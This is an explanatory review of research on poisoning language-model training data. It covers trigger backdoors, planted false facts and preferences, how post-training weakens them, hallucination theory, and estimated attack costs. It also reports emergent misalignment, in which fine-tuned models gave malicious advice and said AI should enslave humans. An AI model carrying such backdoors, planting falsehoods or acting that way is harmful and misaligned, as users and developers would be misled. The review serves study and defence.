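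Six of the image collections have since added digital fingerprints, which allow a user to reject any picture that has changed. Three collections published after the paper first appeared came without them. One reason may be that the check also rejects good images, since resizing a picture changes its fingerprint. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

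For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed saving the articles in random order, or delaying the release of each snapshot so that editors had time to catch false edits. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now lists the old text snapshots as deprecated and directs users to a newer export. It gives no reason for the change and does not mention a delay for review, so it is unclear whether the weakness remains.

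The weakness matters less than it once did, at least for English models. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, 1.5% of the Pile, a later open collection of training text, and 0.04% of the text in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. The Wikipedia snapshot in that mixture dates from March 2023, more than two years before the model came out, so an attacker who wanted to influence Olmo 3 in 2024 would have had to plant text elsewhere on the web.

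### What commercial developers disclose

The counts in *Olmo 3* are available because its developers released their data, filters and code. The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude publish nothing comparable about their models.

A California law, AB 2013, has pushed AI developers to disclose a little more. Since 1 January 2026, it has required them to describe their training data publicly. The description must cover the sources of the data, the types of content and any modifications, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. In principle, "modifications" should include filtering and rewriting. But according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, a law firm's briefing, the law requires only a "high-level" summary, does not define that term and has no compliance mechanism.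 A company could probably satisfy the law by stating that it filters its data, without saying what the filters remove.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures. Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), calls OpenAI's a short summary and expects many other developers to model theirs on these first examples. If so, brief summaries may become the norm.

OpenAI has also resisted more specific requirements. At a California hearing in December 2025, its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, argued against making AI companies tell rights holders which works they had trained on. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tells Calif. to Nix Copyright Disclosure* (2025) reports that he pointed instead to the company's cooperation with publishers, including its contract with the Associated Press.

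Licensed text is harder to poison than the open web, because a stranger cannot add a comment to a news agency's archive. A developer that relied heavily on licensed text would be less exposed than the 0.13% suggests. In Olmo 3's mixture, pages from Common Crawl make up 76% of the text, and academic documents make up most of the rest. The shares for OpenAI's and Anthropic's current models are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much protection their licensing contracts provide.

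Companies may have a security reason for saying little. Graf and colleagues warn that if a pipeline is open, attackers can run the same filters themselves and revise whatever fails. But when the researchers tried this with GPT-4.1, it did not help much. Knowing which websites a developer favours might help an attacker more, but a company could describe how it handles comments without revealing that.

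How a company handles comments could matter more than any of its filters. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before extracting a page's text, or screen them separately from the article. They also suggest treating text that has appeared since the previous crawl as riskier, which would reverse Dolma 3's practice of keeping the latest near-copy. They tested none of these measures. A developer that reliably removed comments would reduce the 0.13% to almost nothing, but would lose the useful comments too. It isn't publicly known whether any of the large companies removes them.

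## How much false text does it take to change what a model says?

The figure of 250 documents comes from what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining, which Anthropic and its two British partners published in October 2025 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each model's training text.

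Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. To test whether the models had learned to write nonsense after the trigger phrase, the researchers added the phrase to 300 prompts and measured how much less predictable the output became. A rise of 50 on their scale meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough.

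The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest and only 0.00016% for the largest. They contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because more training text gives an attacker more places to plant documents while the number needed stays almost the same.

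They found the same pattern for other behaviours. In one test, they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave similar results.

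None of these models learned a false statement, though, and a false claim about a well-known subject has to outweigh the pages that state the truth. A model's training data might include 250 articles that name Marseille as the capital of France, but also millions of passages that name Paris.

Souly and colleagues describe their backdoors as a narrow set and leave open whether more complex behaviours would take more data. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. When they kept training the German-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

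### Planting claims without a trigger

In 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted false claims in pretraining data and tracked them through post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens.

The poison consisted of chats in which an assistant always took the same side in a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other fifty had a right answer, and the assistant always gave the wrong one, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. The researchers then post-trained the models, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they asked new questions about the same comparisons and checked which of two prepared replies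 each model gave a higher probability.

The poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. After post-training, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both states to match.

It is hard to say how large a problem this would be for users. Zhang, Rando and colleagues called an effect persistent if they could still measure it after post-training, so a shift of a few percentage points would qualify. Testing which of two prepared replies a model prefers also doesn't show how often it would write the false one on its own.

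However, the dose for each claim was much smaller than 0.1%. The hundred comparisons appear to have shared the poisoned text, which would give each about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training text. The paper's abstract also mentions an attack that persisted at 0.001%, but that attack made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers did not repeat the false-claim test with less poisoned text.

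In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 articles of medical misinformation, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

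TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information with the same amount of false text. That total presumably includes mistakes that a model trained without the false text would also have made, so the 4.8% increase is a better measure of its effect. The increase was measured with adversarial prompts, though, which are not typical of what patients ask.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. This is unsurprising, since a benchmark averages over many questions, few of which will be about the planted subject. So a developer can't rule out this kind of poisoning by checking benchmark scores.

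Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. Their screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about one in five of the passages it flagged was a false alarm. Because the screen examines only answers, a hospital could use it without seeing the model's training data. But the screen needs a reliable database of the subject, and none exists for most of what people ask chatbots.

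### How much does post-training remove?

Graf and colleagues tracked planted preferences through post-training in models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They planted preferences for Boeing over Airbus, Citroen over Renault and Pfizer over Moderna, each in separate models. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

They measured how often a model rated a sentence favouring the planted company as more probable than the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 52% and 55% before post-training, so they had almost no preference. The table shows how much the largest dose changed the score, compared with a clean model of the same size.

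| Parameters | Shift before post-training (points) | Shift after post-training (points) | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Post-training therefore removed most of the effect at every size, and over 85% of it in the two largest models. With the smaller doses, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept a slightly larger share of the effect, about a fifth. The shift that remained in that model hardly depended on the dose. It was 2.3 points with the smallest dose and 2.6 points with a hundred times as much poison. The scores come from only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, so differences this small may be noise.

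The format of the planted text also mattered. The results above are for text formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. When the researchers removed the chat labels, so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment, it shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before post-training but had no measurable effect afterwards.

Graf and colleagues don't explain why larger models kept less. A larger model may be better at keeping kinds of text apart, so a preference it picked up from web comments would have less influence on how it writes as an assistant. That would fit the result for unlabelled comments, but nobody has tested it here.

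These findings are compatible with those of Zhang, Rando and colleagues. A shift of 2.6 points might be measurable but too small for a user to notice. The two groups also post-trained their models differently. Graf and colleagues used only example answers, whereas Zhang, Rando and colleagues added a second stage and still found an effect in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The trend in the table may not hold for commercial models with hundreds of times as many parameters. Souly and colleagues describe earlier evidence on persistence as inconclusive. They cite research by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, although the researchers planted them after pretraining. A backdoor may also last longer than a false claim because ordinary post-training examples never contain its trigger.

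### True statements on the other side

The experiments so far varied the amount of poisoned text given to a model, but not the number of true statements about the same subject that came with it. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) varied the balance between false and true statements.

The researchers took finished models from Qwen2.5, an open family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They continued pretraining these models, as a developer might to update a model, but only on text about 52 facts. Each fact had a true answer and a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France, or 79 and 78 for the atomic number of gold. The text imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic writing.

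| Share of the training texts that were false | How often the models gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model |

Even when half the texts were false, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time. Their original pretraining evidently still influenced their answers. According to the abstract, "moderate" poisoning of 50–100% changed over 55% of answers, but in the detailed results this holds only near the top of that range.

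A model usually kept giving the right answer over a long stretch of training, then switched to the false one within a short stretch. A developer who tested the model early in an update could therefore see no sign of a falsehood that it started repeating later.

The false answers only partly carried over to another language. The researchers trained the models on English text and then asked the same questions in Russian. The models gave fewer correct answers than before, but they were more likely to give an unclear answer than the planted one.

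These percentages can't be applied to ordinary pretraining. The last text the models were trained on was entirely about the 52 facts, so it had far more influence than it would have if scattered through trillions of tokens. Some of the planted text also wasn't clearly false. One fact was that hockey players hit a puck, and the false answer was "ball", but one sample article described a street hockey tournament, where players do use a ball. A model could learn that without learning anything false about ice hockey.

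### Plausible claims go deeper

A model might repeat a planted claim when asked about it directly but not use it in other answers. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested for this in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model that had already been through post-training. The researchers wanted to know whether developers could deliberately change what a model treats as true, as a tool for AI safety, so they had no reason to keep the amount of false text small.

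For each false claim, the researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned the model being tested on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The planted documents drew on a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, with background and supporting arguments, rather than just repeating one sentence.

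The researchers measured what they call belief depth by checking whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether the claim produced activity inside the network similar to that of true statements. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model used this claim in related tasks, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hard the ovens are run.

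The 24 planted claims ranged from believable to absurd. The believable ones included invented recent events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league. Technical claims that sound right to most people fell in between, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The absurd ones included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

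The model used most of the claims in related tasks and usually kept to them even when the researchers told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. In debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, it often countered with supporting details from the planted documents.

Training on the absurd claims changed the models less deeply. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage stating it. The researchers could also distinguish such claims from true statements by measuring activity inside the network.

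Slocum and colleagues also tried putting the false claim in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it. The model then used the claim in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged. If search results work like such instructions, a falsehood a chatbot has just read may be easier for a user to correct than one it learned in training. The comparison is inexact, because search results are usually less insistent than instructions written to be as convincing as possible.

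Fewer than 40,000 documents can be enough. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per false fact for its main results, and the models trained on them resisted pushback better than models that received the facts in a prompt. But 10,000 documents is still 40 times the number in the backdoor experiment, and fine-tuning concentrates their effect.

### Why varied wording helps

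Slocum and colleagues compared their varied documents with simple paraphrases of one description and concluded that variety was a main reason the claims spread to related tasks. A model can predict a sentence that always appears in the same words by memorising those words. If the claim appears in recipes, news reports and textbooks, they share only the claim, so learning it is a better way to predict them all.

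Varied wording also helps planted text survive deduplication. In Graf and colleagues' training runs, the planted text came from only 40 short question-and-answer pairs for each pair of companies. At the highest dose, the largest model must have been trained on each question-and-answer pair more than 20,000 times. Someone who planted comments that repetitive would succeed only if nobody noticed the repetition.

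Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, tested how long a model retains a false claim after training on it ends. They wrote five paragraphs of outlandish claims, including that mammals arrived 79 million years ago. They inserted 200 rewordings of a paragraph while fine-tuning Google's PaLM-8B, then continued training on ordinary examples. After another 10,000 training steps, the model still predicted the paragraph's unusual keywords. Even with only ten insertions, a trace of some keywords remained at that point.

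Sun and colleagues also wrote versions of the outlandish claims that used the same keywords in unremarkable statements, and versions that put the words in random order. The model forgot both much faster than the originals.

The two groups measured different things, which is why this seems to conflict with the finding that absurd claims are fragile. Sun and colleagues tested whether the model could complete the planted text, while Slocum and colleagues tested whether it would apply and defend the claim. The model may remember an absurd claim without believing it, as people can with rumours. The second test matters more to someone who wants chatbots to mislead people, and claims that sound reasonable do better on it.

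There may also be a way to remove such claims. When Sun and colleagues cancelled about 85% of the changes to the weights at regular intervals during fine-tuning, the outlandish claim almost disappeared and the model still learned its main task. They didn't test this on a full pretraining run, where a developer would want the model to remember many individual facts.

### A fixed number or a fixed share?

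Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. A dose of 0.1% would be 15 billion tokens, and 0.001% would be 150 million. The 250 documents from the backdoor experiment would contribute 420,000 tokens, or about one in 36 million.

How practical it is to plant false claims in such a model depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of articles. Alber and colleagues used 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. TechSpot quotes their estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much training text, so they assumed a fixed share. On the same assumption, an attack on the 15-trillion-token model would take 300,000 articles. If the number is fixed instead, as it was for backdoors, 2,000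 would still be enough.

Generating 300,000 articles would cost less than $750 at the same rate, but getting them into the training data is harder. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, someone would have to try about 230 million pages to place 300,000 texts, or about 1.5 million to place 2,000.

Graf and colleagues trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share of poisoned text meant more poison in a larger model's training data. Their results offer some evidence on how much false text it takes, because we can compare runs with nearly the same amount of poison but very different shares.

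| Poison tokens, approximate | Parameters | Share of training text | Shift before post-training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

Before post-training, the planted preferences seem to have depended on the amount of poison, not its share of the training data. About 260,000 to 284,000 poisoned tokens had a similar effect in both models, although the share was ten times smaller in the larger one. The same was true of the two runs with 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens. When the share was 0.001% in both models, the poison moved the larger one almost four times as far.

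But the clean models were almost evenly split on these preferences, so the poisoned text didn't have to reverse a strong one. The result might be different for a fact that the rest of the training text states repeatedly.

Churina and colleagues' figures suggest that a similar number of false texts has much less effect when true ones accompany them. When all the text was false, they saw a visible shift after about 1,000 training steps, or about 77 false texts per fact (four texts per step, spread over 52 facts). In the run where only 10% of the text was false, the models were trained on about 92 false texts per fact by the end, along with some 830 true ones, and gave the false answer no more than 9% of the time. The comparison is rough because it sets a visible shift early in one run against the final answers in another.

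Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models resolve conflicting claims based on how often each appears or how trustworthy its source looks. If so, one false claim in a convincing imitation of a reference work could influence a model more than several in forum comments.

This evidence suggests that the number of false documents needed depends on how much of the training text covers the same subject, rather than on the total size of the training text. No other text mentions an invented product, however large the collection grows, so a fixed number of documents may be enough. A larger collection contains more true statements about the capital of France, so the number of false ones has to grow roughly in proportion. Most subjects fall between these two cases. An uncommon disease, a small company or a local politician may have only a few hundred pages in the collection,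 so a few thousand false articles could outnumber the true ones.

The existing experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. Zhang, Rando and colleagues gave models of every size the same amount of text, so the number of planted documents and their share of the text always changed together. Souly and colleagues separated the two, but planted gibberish rather than false claims. To test this properly, researchers would have to plant a fixed number of false articles about well-known and obscure facts, train models on increasingly large collections of ordinary text, and put them through full post-training. If the competition explanation is right, false answers about well-known facts should become less common as the collections grow, while those about obscure facts should not.

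## Does a planted falsehood make a model wrong about other things?

The experiments so far counted how often models repeated a planted claim. But the protesters who want to make models worse at everything need the errors to spread to other subjects.

Models invent facts even when every sentence they learned from is true, so bad training text can't be the only cause of hallucination. People often assume that it is the cause, which would imply that more bad text leads to more hallucination.

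### Why models invent facts

A model can give a false date even when nobody has planted one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Sentences about birthdays almost always contain a date, so a model that imitates its training text well writes a date even for someone whose birthday isn't in that text. Birthdays don't follow the kind of patterns that let the model almost always spell words correctly, so learning a million of them doesn't help it predict another.

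To prove that such errors are unavoidable, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, classifying statements as true or false. They use the model as a classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and they test it on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. If a model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in its training text, the rate of false statements in its writing is at least roughly twice its error rate on this test. A model with no information about a set of birthdays misclassifies statements about them about half the time, so nearly every date it writes for those people will be wrong.

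The researchers also give a formula for facts that follow no pattern:

share of false answers ≥ s − 2/F − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them whose subject appears exactly once, F is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The formula holds with at least 99% probability.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then s is 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third subtracts about 1.5 points. If the model is well calibrated, at least 18% of its answers will be false when each person's birthday comes up as often in questions as in the text. With the same s but only a million statements, the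 third term grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%, so the formula gives a much stronger lower bound for large collections.

The number of facts the model saw exactly once helps estimate how many it never saw. The model may still get the facts it saw once right. The formula builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next thing being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of things seen exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday statements are about people who appear once, roughly a fifth of future questions will be about people who don't appear at all.

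This calculation assumes error-free training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) presents an earlier version, which also gives a minimum hallucination rate that doesn't depend on the quality of the data. A planted falsehood about one person doesn't change which other people's birthdays are missing from the training text, so on this account it doesn't make the model more likely to invent those birthdays.

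A model might repeat a planted falsehood where it would otherwise have invented one. If somebody had planted a false birthday for Kalai, DeepSeek-V3 might have given that date three times instead of three different wrong dates, and its accuracy would have been no lower. The planted date would have made the response worse only if the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

The theory doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent them, since most real references appear more than once in the training text. Other errors come from how a model works. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably in part because it processes the word in chunks rather than letters. A related model that spells words out before answering counted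 correctly.

Kalai and colleagues say that errors in training text may raise the error rate further. They define a hallucination as any plausible falsehood, including one the model copied, so this doesn't necessarily support the protesters. They mention copied errors only briefly and don't claim that learning one falsehood makes a model invent others.

### Tests that reward guessing

A pretrained model that has never seen a fact could still learn in post-training to say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this by how they score their models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a model that guesses a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that declines to answer gets nothing.

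OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, is more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51.

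Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. The expected score from answering is 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) tested a simple way to reduce made-up answers on four leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

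Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and they largely blame tests that the whole industry uses. The SimpleQA results support their explanation, though, because two models with almost the same accuracy differed by 49 points in how often they were wrong. How a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty can evidently have a very large effect on how often it is wrong, and people who plant falsehoods have no influence over that training.

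### Myths that many people repeat

Before chatbots became popular, researchers worried more about models repeating common misconceptions. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular myth or misunderstanding. They called such errors "imitative falsehoods" when models made them. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

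More training text makes a model less likely to invent a birthday, because fewer birthdays are missing, but it can also make the model better at reproducing a myth that appears in the text many times. A planted falsehood is like a myth in this respect. Developers have had some success against myths since 2021, and Kalai and colleagues cite several post-training methods that reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

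### Eight models that learned false capitals

The theory gives no reason to expect a planted falsehood to spread to other subjects, but training can have side effects that the theory leaves out. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested for these effects in eight open models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters. They trained each model further on text that gave some countries a false capital, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 false statements per country. They trained matched controls on the same text with the true capitals.

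The researchers first checked whether the models rated the false capital as more probable than the true one. They then tested the models with a game in which a player has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The player asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. If only one answer is wrong, the player still picks the right card. The player follows a fixed rule, so any change in its picks must come from the model's answers.

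The last three columns compare each model with its matched control. I calculated the change in other wrong choices by subtracting the increase in planted choices from the fall in accuracy.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | Planted choices in the game (points) | Game accuracy (points) | Other wrong choices (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | +14.4 | −22.1 | +7.7 |
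| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | +4.0 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | +3.1 | −3.8 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | +4.4 | −5.5 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | +1.7 | −7.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | +10.3 | −26.4 | +16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | +2.4 | −3.3 | +0.9 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | +3.8 | −5.3 | +1.5 |

The models had learned the false capitals almost perfectly, according to the direct test, but seldom used them in the game. This fits the earlier finding that varied wording helps a planted claim spread to related tasks. Tian and Rizoiu describe the training text in most detail for the small Qwen runs, where the false statements came from only five sentence templates. More varied text might lead models to use the false capitals more often in the game.

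The direct test could also miss damage. In runs with 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct choice became the planted one. For the same cases, two models trained on true statements differed in this way in only about three games.

The other wrong choices are the closest this experiment has to errors that nobody planted. Five of the eight models picked them slightly less often or at most 1.5 points more often. Gemma had the largest increase, at 16.1 points.

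Some of these errors come from the way the game works. If a model answers some questions as though France's capital were Paris and others as though it were Berlin, the best match may be a third city that the model never favoured. That seems to have happened with the smallest Qwen model. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions where the true capital and the planted one had different answers, but rose from 73.1% to 76.2% on questions where they had the same answer.

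Gemma's accuracy, by contrast, fell on both kinds of question in a separate run with a smaller dose of false text, from 86.8% to 73.7% and from 89.3% to 70.2%. The false text seems to have made it worse at such questions in general, at least for the countries in the test. This was a single run, but it is the paper's best evidence that a false statement can cause more errors than its content would explain.

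A model can also reason from a false capital to a new error. Tian and Rizoiu asked models about the currency or continent of a country's capital. When one model had to name the capital first, it repeated the planted claim that Chile's capital is Berlin and gave Chile's currency as the euro, although nobody had planted a claim about the currency. When it had to give only the currency, it correctly answered the Chilean peso. Across 231 such questions put to three copies of the model trained on different false capitals, the answer fitted the false city 63 times when the model named the capital first and once when it gave only the answer.

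### The same loss after true training

The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B for damage to unrelated knowledge using MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to college mathematics. They trained one version of the model on the claim that Beijing is the capital of Spain and another on the claim that the spleen is on the right side of the body. For each, they trained a control on the true statement.

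| MMLU accuracy | Before this training | After true statements | After false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.4% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| Position of the spleen | 77.4% | 69.6% | 69.3% |

Training a model on a falsehood about the spleen lowered its general knowledge score by eight points, but training it on true statements about the spleen, as a control, lowered the score almost as much. The falsehood itself accounted for 0.2 to 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The rest of the drop probably occurred because a model partly forgets other things when it is trained on only one subject.

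The result varied somewhat with the method. When the researchers put five worked examples before each question, the model trained on false statements scored 1.16 points below its control, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. When they repeated the capital training with other random seeds, one false-trained model scored 10.4 points above its control, because the control scored unusually low. Because scores varied this much, the experiment can't rule out a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely.

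Like the benchmarks in the medical experiment, MMLU did not detect the planted falsehood itself. Only two of its questions ask where the spleen is, and the model trained on false statements answered both correctly, even though it preferred the wrong side in all 12 of the researchers' own tests.

### Invented numbers in a true story

The capitals were artificial, so Tian and Rizoiu also used a false story that had actually circulated. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences and had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires.

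The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on these posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the tokens. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 from those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered questions that didn't mention arson.

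Only seven of those 15 answers gave the planted figure of 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. A search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. In a further test, the model learned the false story from passages that described "arrests for arson", even when they gave the correct number, 24.

Models made up numbers such as 13, which was in neither the police statement nor the posts, about as often after training on the corrected posts as after training on the false ones. They gave a wrong count of people charged over deliberate fires in 18 of 36 answers after the corrected posts, 17 of 36 after the false posts, and 2 of 36 after neutral training. Training on a few passages about the fires, true or false, was apparently enough for the models to discuss the charges but not to get the number right.

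When the question included the correct legal categories, none of the 12 answers repeated the claim of arson arrests, although three still gave the wrong number of charges. AI search could therefore protect users from some falsehoods that a model learned in training, if it retrieves an accurate page.

### Does later training undo the damage?

A falsehood does not always fade as training continues. In one set of runs with the false capitals, the researchers trained the models further on geography text that left out the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

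Training on the true capitals worked much better on the direct test. In one experiment, the models then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons. But their accuracy in the game fell to 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking cards at random. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training.

The player picked the planted city in only 25 of 825 games, so few of these errors repeated the planted falsehood. The corrected models had become almost useless at the yes-or-no questions, answering "true" about half the time whatever the right answer was. A developer who checked only whether the model now favoured Paris would have concluded that the correction had worked.

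This is the clearest case of wider damage in the paper, but the poisoning was unusual because false statements replaced every true statement about those capitals. In another experiment, the researchers kept the true statements and added the false ones. The poisoned models then scored 82.7% after correction, down from 88.8%, and the comparison with the controls was inconsistent. This second experiment is closer to what someone planting falsehoods on the web could do, because posting a false page doesn't remove the true ones. Both experiments used one model and three runs. When the researchers tried the replacement method with Llama, the control models also lost much of their ability to play the game.

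### Training that does spread

Some other kinds of training do make models worse at things the training text never covered. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on question-and-answer pairs, some of which contained facts that were new to it (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*). According to a summary by Kalai and colleagues, hallucination fell at first and later rose. The rise came as the model eventually learned the new facts. Those facts were true, so the experiment suggests that fine-tuning on new material can increase hallucination even when it contains no falsehoods.

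In a 2025 follow-up, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun and colleagues found that learning one surprising statement can make a model bring it into unrelated contexts. They called this priming and reduced it by changing how the model learned from the new text.

Fine-tuning on bad behaviour has produced more alarming results. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on other subjects, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It also did worse on TruthfulQA. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues got similar behaviour by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

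In these experiments, the fine-tuning set consisted entirely of bad answers given by the assistant. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. A false claim in a blog post doesn't show the assistant how to treat its users, so there is less reason to expect the same effect. Publishing a web page also doesn't normally add examples to a developer's post-training data.

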